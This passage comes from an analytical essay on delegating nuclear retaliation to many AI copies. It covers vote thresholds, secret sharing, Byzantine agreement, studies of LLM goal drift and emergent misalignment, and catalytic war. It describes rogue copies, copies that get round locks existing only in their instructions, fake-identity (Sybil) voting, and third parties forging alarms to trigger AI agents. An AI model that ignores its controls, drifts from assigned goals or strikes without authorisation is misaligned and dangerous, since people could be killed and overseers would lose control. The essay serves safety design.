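- The chance that exactly two are is 1,770 × 0.05² × 0.95^58, or 22.6 per cent.

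A rule that needs two copies fails when there are fewer than two, which has a probability of about 19 per cent, so it works 81 per cent of the time. A rule that needs three also fails when there are exactly two, so it works 58 per cent of the time.

The same steps give the risk of an unauthorized strike. In a given year, the chance that no copy goes rogue is 94.174 per cent, the chance that exactly one does is 5.656 per cent, and the chance that exactly two do is 0.167 per cent. The chance that two or more go rogue is therefore 0.170 per cent, and the chance that three or more do is about 0.003 per cent.

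| Copies that must agree | Retaliation succeeds after an attack | Unauthorized strike in a year, all failures independent | Unauthorized strike in a year, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.003% | 0.012% |
| 4 | 35% | 0.00005% | 0.010% |

The last column assumes that a tenth of rogue failures have a cause that all the copies share, such as a flaw in the weights. Each copy's annual risk is then 1 in 10,000 from the shared cause and 9 in 10,000 from its own faults. The shared cause makes all 60 copies approve at once, so no threshold can bring the annual risk below 0.01 per cent.

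Requiring a second copy to agree looks worthwhile, since it lowers reliability by 14 percentage points but cuts the risk of a rogue strike by a factor of more than 30. Requiring a fourth lowers reliability by another 23 points and, if some failures are shared, barely reduces the risk further.

A coordinator could also raise the threshold and add copies together. With 93 copies and a threshold of two, retaliation is again 95 per cent reliable, and the annual risk is 0.4 per cent if all failures are independent. With 124 copies and a threshold of three, the risk is about 0.03 per cent at the same reliability. Adding copies without a threshold made the force more dangerous, but raising the threshold as well can improve both sides of the always/never problem. This works only if the survivors can combine their approvals and most failures are independent.

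The yearly figures also assume that any two copies that go rogue in the same year can act together. If approvals expired at the end of each day and each rogue copy tried only once, two copies would have to go rogue on the same day. With 60 copies and a threshold of two, the chance of that is about 1 in 200,000 a year. But if rogue copies stayed hidden and waited for others to join them, there would be a 12 per cent chance after ten years that at least two of the 60 had gone rogue. Short-lived approvals and regular restarts from a clean file therefore help, although a restart does not repair a flaw in the weights.

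### Splitting a code among the copies

A rule that two copies must agree offers little protection if each has the whole code. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a code into shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on.

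Suppose the code is 8 and the coordinator wants any three copies to be able to recover it. The coordinator picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 1, and writes the polynomial

f(x) = 8 + 2x + x².

The code is f(0). All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. Copy 1 receives f(1) = 11. Copy 2 receives f(2) = 16, which becomes 3, and copy 3 receives f(3) = 23, which becomes 10. Further copies receive f(4), f(5) and so on.

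For any polynomial of this form, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). When the first three copies combine their shares, they get 33 − 9 + 10 = 34. Dividing by 13 leaves a remainder of 8, which is the code. Copies 1 and 2 alone know only that the code is 24 plus the third share, modulo 13. Each of the 13 possible values of the third share gives a different code, so the two copies can do no better than guess. The same reasoning applies to real codes, which are far longer.

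Shamir's basic method requires someone to assemble the whole code to use it, and a copy that has seen the code can use it again alone. A faulty copy can also submit a false share and spoil the result without the others knowing which copy did it. Later versions of the method let the copies check one another's shares.

*Threshold signatures* deal with the reuse problem. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. In a threshold scheme, each copy uses its share of the key to compute a partial signature on one specific order, and any k partial signatures combine into a complete one. If the number 5 represents the order, the shares above give partial signatures of 11 × 5, 3 × 5 and 10 × 5, or 3, 2 and 11 modulo 13. Combining them as before gives 9 − 6 + 11 = 14, which becomes 1. The full key, 8, would give the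 same result, since 8 × 5 = 40 leaves a remainder of 1, but nobody has assembled it. (In this toy version, anyone could work backwards from the result to the key. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform but extremely hard to reverse.) The signature covers only that order, which can include a target and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse the approval for something else.

The coordinator could use the same mathematics to require a person's consent, for example by writing the code 8 as 3 + 5, giving the 3 to a human officer and dividing the 5 among the copies. However many copies agreed, they could not act without the officer. But cutting the copies off from the officer would stop retaliation, as with any fail-safe default.

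### Locks that copies can get round

A lock restrains a copy only if the system the copy is trying to use enforces it. A nuclear warhead's circuits can do this by preventing detonation without the right signals. A bank or cloud-computing account could similarly reject any command that lacked a valid threshold signature. But if the threshold exists only in the copies' instructions, a rogue copy can ignore it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had vetoes of this kind, which worked only when other agents respected them.

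Retaliation over computer networks is especially hard to lock. A copy with an internet connection and the skill to break into computers can attack on its own, because the victim's machines don't check whether two other copies agreed. The coordinator could lock the connection instead, so that the copies' network blocks outgoing traffic that lacks a valid approval. That protects people only if the copy can't reach the internet another way.

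If a coordinator duplicates a running copy, the duplicate has the same share as the original. Under Shamir's scheme this does no harm by itself, because two identical shares are the same point on the curve and count once. The danger is that one copy, or an intruder, obtains several different shares. A data centre that hosts 20 of the 60 copies may have 20 shares in its memory and backups, so one intrusion there could defeat any threshold up to 20. Security therefore depends more on the number of separately protected places than on the number of copies.

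A simple count of votes is weaker still, because one copy could open several accounts and vote from each, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Signatures do not prevent this unless someone trustworthy decides beforehand which keys belong to which copies. The Hugging Face agents had no such list, so an agent that published five keys under five names could have passed for five agents. A coordinator can make a list before contact is lost, but if the list is fixed, replacement copies started after an attack cannot vote, even though that is when they might be needed most.

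### Agreeing when some members lie

A threshold ensures that enough copies approve an action. It doesn't ensure that the honest copies all reach the same decision, which matters if they have to choose one response together or all stop at a ceasefire. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied how a group could reach such agreement when some members lie (*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, 1980). Two years later they described the problem using Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A *Byzantine* fault has since meant any misbehaviour, including telling different members different things.

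Three members cannot be sure of agreeing if one of them may lie. Suppose C gives an order to A and B, who then tell each other what they heard. A hears "strike" from C, but B claims that C said "hold". If B is lying, A should obey C and strike. If instead C told B to hold and A falsely reports "strike", B should hold. Now suppose C is the liar and told A to strike and B to hold. Each receives the same messages as before, so A strikes and B holds, although both are honest. A fourth member solves the problem, because each honest member can then take the majority of three reports.

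A group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. If 3f were enough, one could divide them into three blocks of f, treat each block as a single member and solve the problem for three members with one faulty, which is impossible. Signed orders remove this requirement when messages arrive within a known time, because they let one member prove to another that a third contradicted itself, but not when delays are unbounded. In that case, a member of a group of n can't wait for more than n − f replies, since the f faulty members may stay silent. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f, and this overlap must be larger than f to be sure of including an honest member, so n must exceed 3f.

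By this rule, 60 copies can tolerate 19 faulty ones, but any decision then needs replies from 41. An attack that left only four copies would make a decision impossible. If the four could safely treat themselves as a new group, they would tolerate one liar, while a group of three would tolerate none. Network damage can also prevent agreement without splitting the network. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, cite a further condition, that the number of liars must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose loss would disconnect it. To tolerate two liars, the network must therefore stay connected after losing any four members.

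Language models that simply talk to each other often do much worse than the well-designed procedures these theorems describe. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers and asked them to settle on one. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number, and none was malicious, but only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, 15.8 per cent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Merely mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Most failures were stalls, not agreement on a bad number, so in a retaliatory force they would be "always" failures, in which the force doesn't act when it should.

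Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using a still smaller model, and added malicious agents that pushed the numbers apart. With six malicious agents among 21, which is within the theorem's limit, the group never agreed in 30 trials. They then had an ordinary program between the agents discard the highest and lowest proposals each round, removing as many from each end as there were malicious agents. Agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. But the malicious agents proposed extreme numbers, which this filter is designed to remove, and a subtler liar could get past it. The method also needs proposals that can be sorted from low to high, which plans for retaliation can't be.

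All these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the Hugging Face agents managed far more complicated coordination, so better models would probably fail less often. The improvement from the filter still suggests using conventional software to count votes and the models only for judgement.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents solving school mathematics problems kept their consensus with up to six malicious members out of seven, far more than the classical limit of one third. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to members who can rely only on each other's reports, because an agent can check a mathematical answer for itself. An isolated copy couldn't do the same if another copy told it that a distant city was gone.

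How the agents weigh one another's answers matters too. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a method that trusts agents according to the confidence they report. When one malicious agent out of seven claimed to be completely confident, the group's average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent. It stayed at 69.5 per cent when each agent judged the others' answers itself. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to agents with better reputations. Reputation is harder to fake than confidence, but a copy would earn it in peacetime, so it may be a poor guide to how the copy would judge its first real attack.

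### One judgement counted sixty times

Voters can also multiply without any fraud. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often agents running on the same model make the same mistakes. If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, their answers carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The correlation was 0.70 for one of Meta's Llama models, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the same formula, 60 copies would also be worth 1.4. The measured value hardly changed between five agents and 40, and a market of ten agents was slightly less accurate than one agent alone.

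The agents traded one after another and could see the market price, which might have made them more alike. But when copies of the same model answered separately, the correlation was still 0.59, and it averaged 0.68 across four models. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect. Training on which answers people prefer seems to be part of the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had suggested such training as one reason different companies' models make similar forecasting errors. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model from before and after this training, and found that the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, which made them worth about two independent agents.

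Suppose two copies must agree before either can act, each misjudges an alarm 30 per cent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.59. If one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.70, or about 71 per cent. The second copy therefore catches about 29 per cent of the first copy's mistakes, while an independent judge with the same error rate would catch 70 per cent.

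A shared alarm can defeat a threshold even if the copies respond to it independently. In the earlier example, an ambiguous alarm occurred once in 50 years, and each of the 60 copies had a 5 per cent chance of responding with a strike. At least three copies would approve a strike in 58 per cent of these alarms, so a threshold of three leaves an annual risk of about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.003 per cent.

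All 60 copies are running during a false alarm, but a real attack may leave only a few. A fixed threshold is therefore easiest to reach when nothing has happened. Requiring agreement from a share of the surviving copies would help, but isolated copies do not know how many others have survived.

### When the survivors cannot reach each other

The reliability figures so far apply when every surviving copy can contact the others. Suppose the 60 copies run in 20 data centres, three in each, and an attack cuts all the links between the centres. If any copy can act alone, retaliation still succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If two must agree, they have to be in the same centre. The chance that a given centre has at least two willing survivors is about 0.7 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 14 per cent. If three must agree, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.25 per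 cent. An attacker who knew the rule could leave most of the copies running and still prevent retaliation by cutting cables.

A low threshold doesn't prevent split-brain either. With a threshold of three, 60 copies could split into as many as 20 groups, each able to act on its own. Preventing this requires a majority of the original membership, or 31 copies. But in this example, only about three copies on average would be able and willing to retaliate after an attack, so a threshold of 31 would rule out retaliation almost completely.

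As a compromise, the threshold could fall over time. The weapons might require 31 approvals on the first day without contact and only three after a week. This would give the leaders time to restore communications and eventually let a small group of survivors act. But after that week, two groups of four copies that could not reach each other would both be able to act, even if only one had heard of a ceasefire. If both groups needed the same weapon, it could reject the second order, but this would not help if each group had its own weapons.

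Lowering the number of copies that must agree when contact is lost also gives an advantage to whoever cuts contact. Three rogue copies that could not persuade 28 others might instead cut their own links, wait a week and act alone. The weapon would have to distinguish this from a real decapitation using only its clock and the messages that reached it.

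## How separated copies come to differ in beliefs and values

A threshold rule assumes that the copies who must agree still judge things in the same way. Copies of one model have the same weights, but after a week or a year apart they may no longer reach the same conclusions. They may have seen different evidence or may interpret the same instruction differently. Their values may also have changed, so that they would choose different actions even if they agreed on the facts and on what the instruction meant.

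A coordinator needs to know whether a separated copy has a false belief, has misread its instructions, or has come to care about different things. News can correct a false belief and clearer wording can correct a misreading, but neither would change what the copy cares about.

### Two copies that both reason correctly

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two copies in different cities have lost contact with the coordinator and with each other. Out of 1,000 such silences, 100 would result from attacks on the country and 900 from ordinary outages. Each copy has a sensor that goes off in 90 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of outages, and the sensors' errors are independent. A copy may retaliate only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that an attack has happened.

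Copy A's sensor goes off. This would happen in 90 of the 100 attacks and nine of the 900 outages, so A puts the chance of an attack at 90 out of 99, or 91 per cent, and retaliates. Copy B's sensor does not go off, which would happen in 10 of the attacks and 891 of the outages, so B puts the chance at about 1 per cent and does nothing.

Neither copy has made a mistake, and they have the same weights, instructions and values. But if they had compared readings, both would have concluded that the chance of an attack was about 50 per cent, and neither would have retaliated. The problem grows with the number of copies. If 60 copies each had such a sensor, there would be a 45 per cent chance that at least one sensor went off during an ordinary outage. If the copy with that sensor could act alone, it would strike, because it could not learn that the other sensors had not gone off.

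A theorem seems to rule out this kind of disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, must assign the same final probability to an event if their final probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

The proof averages over all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. If A's answer would be 70 per cent in all of them, whatever its private evidence, then the average is also 70 per cent. B's answer must equal the same average, so it is 70 per cent too.

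Copies of one model probably come closer to having the same priors than any two people do. But common knowledge requires more than each copy knowing the other's answer. In an example adapted from Aumann, four situations are equally likely, and an attack has happened in situations 1 and 4. Copy A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Copy B can tell only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, A puts the chance of an attack at one half and B puts it at one third, and each can work out the other's estimate. But B cannot rule out situation 3, in which A would not know whether B's estimate was one third or one. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, and the copies can disagree. If the threshold for retaliation were 40 per cent, only A would strike.

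The theorem also requires both copies to update their probabilities correctly, and to know this about each other. Language models don't reliably do so.

If the copies could talk, they would do better to exchange evidence than conclusions, because a conclusion does not show how much evidence supports it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and so should someone who has seen three heads and one tail, which is four times as much evidence. Aumann's result implies that two people who kept exchanging revised estimates would eventually agree, but this could take several rounds of messages, and a damaged network might not deliver them.

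### What unreliable messages cannot do

Computer scientists study this difficulty through the *coordinated-attack problem*. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack until B confirms. B then doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, so he won't attack until A confirms that, and so on.

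Sending more messages cannot guarantee that the two generals attack together. If any plan could guarantee a joint attack, one such plan would need the fewest delivered messages. Under that plan, whoever sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan uses as few as possible. The only plan left uses no messages, and then one general never hears of the attack.

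*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) showed that the generals lack common knowledge. Any plan that guarantees a simultaneous attack must make the attack common knowledge by the time it happens. But if messages may fail to arrive, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. The same holds if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time.

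Messages can still be useful, even though this result limits what copies can guarantee. In the sensor example, one report from B would be enough to stop A, even if B never learned that the report had arrived. Halpern and Moses also note that generals who accept a small risk of failure can coordinate. If A sends ten messengers, each with an independent even chance of getting through, and B attacks if any of them arrives, A has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking alone. This calculation wouldn't hold for copies whose messages were jammed, because jamming could block all ten at once.

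The impossibility result assumes that the generals stay in camp if no message gets through. Copies with a fail-deadly default could all strike without communicating, but they would have the generals' problem in stopping. If each copy would stop only when certain that the others were stopping too, none would ever stop. The designer can avoid this by having each copy stop as soon as it receives a valid order, whatever the others do.

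A shared clock is an important exception. At five o'clock, everyone who can see the same clock has common knowledge that it is five o'clock, so an order that expires at a fixed time can end for all the copies without any message. Real clocks differ slightly, so the copies would stop within a few seconds of each other, which is close enough for most purposes.

### The submarine B-59

The same event can also mean different things to different people. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American warships in the Atlantic were trying to force B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes repeated rounds of depth charges on 27 October that the US Navy meant as signals. The crew had difficulty telling a signal from an attack. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser,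 the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach his superiors.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. The most dramatic comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, whose recollections Mozgovoi (2002) published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov said Savitsky gave the order to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. In his account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

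Popular accounts of the incident describe a veto. In The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Savitsky believed war had started and ordered a launch, but it needed the officers' unanimous consent and Arkhipov refused. Another article in the magazine, *Did You Know?* (2020), says Maslennikov had agreed to the launch and two officers' approval would normally have been enough. Arkhipov had a say only because he was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade and happened to be aboard. Orlov's description of the decision to surface mentions a consultation but no vote.

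Arkhipov's own account, given in a talk in Moscow (*Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1997), differs again. He attacked a 1995 newspaper article headlined "In Case of Ambush—Use Nuclear Weapons", so even the submarines' standing orders were in dispute. According to the History News Network, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and firing more than 300 shells, and a searchlight that blinded the men on the bridge and shocked the captain. If men were on the bridge, the submarine had already surfaced, but Orlov placed the outburst before it surfaced. The National Security Archive thinks Arkhipov implicitly confirmed that the captain could have used the torpedo, but it calls Orlov's story of an order to assemble the torpedo controversial.

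The accounts do support the more modest conclusion that an isolated crew had to interpret frightening and ambiguous events, and that its captain had others to help interpret them. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and faulty equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once, and that American forces were unaware of the danger. An isolated AI copy might have nobody to consult except another copy of the same model, which would often make the same mistake.

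How a copy interprets its instructions may also depend on its job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in which an agent assigned to check others' work rejects results that already meet the overall goal, because it gives too much weight to its own role. Two copies could diverge in a similar way if one were assigned to detect attacks and the other to catch false alarms. If both had the instruction "retaliate if the leadership has been destroyed" and heard a junior minister speaking on the radio, one might conclude that the leadership had survived and the other that only a remnant was left.

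### An order that outlived its war

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to keep fighting and not to surrender. Those orders lost their purpose when Japan surrendered the following August, but they included no condition for ending them, and Onoda fought on until 1974. He and his companions reportedly killed about 30 islanders in the decades after the war.

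At first, four soldiers stayed in the hills together and had much the same evidence. One, Yuichi Akatsu, left in 1949 and surrendered the next year. The other three took his departure as a reason to be more careful. When aircraft later dropped letters and photographs from their families, the three soldiers decided these were a trick.

This reasoning can be consistent. Suppose a copy thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the war is over, and believes that an enemy still at war would fake news of a truce as often as a government at peace would announce a real one. Such news is then equally likely whether or not the war is over, so the copy should stay at 5 per cent however much of it arrives, just as more leaflets could not have persuaded a man who reasoned this way.

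Evidence that an enemy would find hard to produce can persuade the copy to stop. Suppose the copy puts the chance of peace at 5 per cent. If it thinks a signed order to stop would reach it half the time in a real truce, and that an enemy could forge one only 1 time in 10,000, then receiving a single signed order raises that chance to 99.6 per cent. The arrival of Onoda's former commander seems to have been this kind of evidence for him. A coordinator would need to choose such proof before losing contact, and make sure that someone could still supply it after an attack.

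Onoda's loyalty did not change in 29 years. His case shows the risk of agents keeping the same values while the world changes around them.

### Goals that drift

Language models can have the opposite problem, drifting from an assigned goal without being told to change it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this by having agents manage investments in a simulated stock market. The goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no investment served both. In one test, the agents were put under pressure by news and emails that favoured the other goal but never told them to switch. The researchers ran each test with 20 random variations and compared the agents' choices with those they made without pressure. If an agent normally put 80 per cent of its budget into shares that served its goal but only 60 per cent under pressure, its drift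 score was 0.2.

All four models drifted when their instructions only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Telling them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for up to 64 rounds as a means to an end, then recognise that this phase was over and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old shares. Across the models, failing to undo earlier choices was a bigger problem than making new bad ones. A retaliating copy with this weakness might stop launching new attacks after a truce but leave existing ones running.

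The agents usually drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long string of one repeated token, so the length of the text alone did not seem to cause the drift. The agents drifted more when the context contained many examples of nonsensical replies, apparently because they copied the pattern. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

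Newer models drift less under pressure, but some continue the drift of a model they take over from. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its record still in their context, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a harder version, in which the goal had also changed along the way, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

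When a force replaces a lost copy, the new copy needs its predecessor's notes to know what has happened, as the new coordinator did in the Hugging Face incident. But it may also pick up the predecessor's drift in beliefs and values from those notes.

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues resembles Onoda's situation more closely. They let a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed its standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. But the researchers sent no message announcing the change, so the result does not show that these models would ignore a clear order to stop.

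Some of the behaviour in these studies does not reflect a change of values. GPT-5 mini went from imperfect to consistent compliance when Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget to be invested included the shares an agent already held, so it had apparently misunderstood the original instruction. Results also varied considerably between runs of the same model, which suggests that copies with identical weights could diverge because of small differences in what they had read.

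The models showed less inherited drift in a second test, where they ranked emergency room patients. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may explain this. Both studies gave the agents two clearly opposed goals, so they provide little evidence about harder judgements. Neither tested loss of contact, retaliation or months of operation, and stronger models have appeared since. Arike and colleagues also note that they studied only goals given in instructions, not goals acquired in training.

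### Conventions and further training

Groups of copies can also develop habits that nobody assigned. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Two agents that chose the same name earned a reward, and each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. In groups of 24 to 200, one name eventually became standard without any leader. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. A large enough minority that kept choosing a different name could make the rest switch to it.

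Copies separated into two groups could therefore develop different conventions, for example about how many reports are needed to confirm an attack. If the groups later made contact, they might misread each other. This is a conjecture, because the experiment concerned arbitrary names and did not divide a group that had already settled on one. Such conventions are not values, but they can affect who gets hurt.

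Further training could change a copy more deeply, because it alters the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the flawed code was for a security class. The researchers chose the training data rather than drawing it from the ordinary experience of isolated agents. But the experiment suggests that if copies kept learning from their own records, small differences between those records could give them different values, and they would no longer be copies in the sense used here.

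### Keeping copies alike, and what it costs

Freezing the weights is the simplest protection against this last danger. A coordinator can check that two weight files are identical by comparing short fingerprints computed from them. But frozen copies cannot learn from their mistakes through training, and nobody can repair a flaw in the weights of a copy that is out of reach. Freezing also doesn't prevent the other kinds of divergence. The models in both investment studies drifted because of what was in their context, even though their weights were frozen.

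Freezing the weights does not keep copies' beliefs the same either. The two copies with different sensor readings had the same weights and values but put the chance of an attack at 91 and 1 per cent. Copies have to update their beliefs to be useful, because a copy that took in nothing new after losing contact could not recognise an attack or learn of a truce. But a copy that can read new messages may still distrust them if they conflict with what it learned in training. For example, it might doubt the announcement of a truce signed by a government that came to power after its training.

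Regular resets can remove drift that builds up in a copy's context. The coordinator could have each copy restart every day with the original instructions and an empty memory. But a copy that heard of a truce on Tuesday would forget it by Wednesday, and one that had already retaliated might do so again. A protected log could keep signed orders and a record of the copy's actions. The log should be short, because a full account of earlier reasoning could pass on the drift the reset was meant to remove. Yet a log of orders alone would leave out evidence of a false alarm, such as a week of normal radio traffic.

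An order that expires can end without anyone correcting the copy's beliefs or values. If Onoda's order had ended after two years unless someone renewed it, he would have been free to go home by the end of 1946, even if Japan had still been fighting. As with any delegated authority, jamming could outlast the order. The weapon itself would have to enforce the expiry date, in case a copy whose values had changed ignored it.

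While the copies are in contact, the coordinator can compare them regularly. To help find out why they disagree, it can give each copy the same invented crisis several times, both with and without its memories. If the answers clearly differ without memories, the copies' weights or instructions probably differ. If the answers differ only with memories, the cause is something the copies have read or done. Letting them exchange evidence would then show whether they disagree only because they know different facts.

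Comparing the copies can show that they differ, but not which of them is wrong. If most of the copies had drifted in the same direction, the one that still followed its original goal would look faulty. Letting the copies compare notes can also spread drift or lead them to conform, so it is safer for the coordinator to question them separately. Comparisons also stop when contact is lost, which is when the copies begin to diverge most freely.

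When a copy regains contact after being cut off for a month, a cautious coordinator might accept its evidence but not let it approve any action until it passes a fresh comparison. This rule would keep a copy with changed values from helping to start a war. But the copies that had been cut off might be the only ones that saw a real attack, and the rule would deny them a vote while the others decided whether to believe them.

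## Third parties that set off retaliation on purpose

If isolation makes a copy more likely to retaliate, anyone who can isolate it may be able to start a war. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 were accidents, but a third party that wanted a war could cut off a copy's communications, trigger a false alarm and make someone else look responsible.

### What makes a conflict catalytic

Strategists took up this danger in the late 1950s, when they expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and several of his contemporaries wrote of their fear that a small nuclear power might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union while staying out of it. Such a war was called catalytic, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged.

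James Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, traces how the definition of catalytic war widened. In Donald Kobe's 1962 theory, a third party attacks one nuclear power, which blames the other and retaliates. Fred Iklé had described a version without a real attack, in which a false alert persuades a state to strike first. Johnson's own definition, taken from Kahn, also covers a third party that makes an existing conflict worse. The three parties don't have to be states. For example, a criminal group that tricked two firms' defensive AI agents into attacking each other would set off a small catalytic conflict.

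Johnson treats catalytic war as a kind of accidental war because neither of the two rivals intends it. But the third party that instigates it does intend it. This matters to anyone designing safeguards because a third party, unlike a power failure, might look for the one alarm that nobody has tested.

A false-flag attack, in which the attacker poses as someone else, can set off such a conflict, but many false flags have a more modest aim. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, cite the American finding that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The Russians apparently wanted to avoid blame, not to start a Korean war. The victims' leaders were also still in charge and could investigate before responding, which an isolated copy could hardly do.

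Narang uses "catalytic" in yet another sense. In his catalytic posture, a small nuclear state hopes to draw a patron into a crisis on its side, as Israel and South Africa once planned. The patron knows who wants its help and can refuse, whereas the third party in a catalytic conflict usually hides its role and wants the other two to fight each other.

### What a third party could forge

A third party could deceive an isolated retaliator about four things:

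| What the third party forges | Evidence that would expose it | Why an isolated copy may lack that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | Separate instruments that show no blast, radiation or damage | It may have one sensor, or several that share a network |
| An order | An invalid signature, an outdated serial number, or a denial from the supposed sender | It cannot call the sender back |
| The coordinator's silence | Another channel that still works, or signs of normal life where the coordinator is | The third party may have cut those channels too |
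| The attacker's identity | Forensic work and intelligence about the real culprit | Both take time and usually people |

Physical evidence is usually the hardest to fake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how treaty inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. A copy with access to such instruments would be much harder to fool than one that relied on news reports.

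However, a third party with its own nuclear weapon could set off sensors like Perimeter's with one real detonation instead of faking one. It would then have to fake only the attacker's identity, which those sensors could not check.

### What a signature can and cannot show

Cryptography protects well against forged orders. A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key signed exactly that message, but not that the key was still in the right hands or that the message is true. If the American warning centre had signed its reports in 1979, the data from the simulated attack would have carried a valid signature. An official who believed a forged video could also sign a genuine order to retaliate.

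The signature on an old order also stays valid, so a third party could record the order and resend it unless it has a serial number or an expiry date. Requiring several signatures doesn't help if the same forged evidence has deceived every signer. Signatures prove little without a trusted list of keys, which the agents of July 2026 lacked.

A copy cannot verify who caused a silence, because there is no message to carry a signature. The coordinator could send a signed "all is well" every hour, which a third party could not forge. But the third party could block it, and the copy would know only that the message was missing.

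Signatures work much better when the copies need a message to strike than when they strike because messages have stopped. Suppose a third party controls the network but has none of the keys. If the copies strike only on a signed order, the third party can prevent a strike by blocking the order, but it cannot cause one. If they strike when signed reassurances stop, it can cause a strike by blocking the reassurances.

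### Deterrence when the attacker's identity is uncertain

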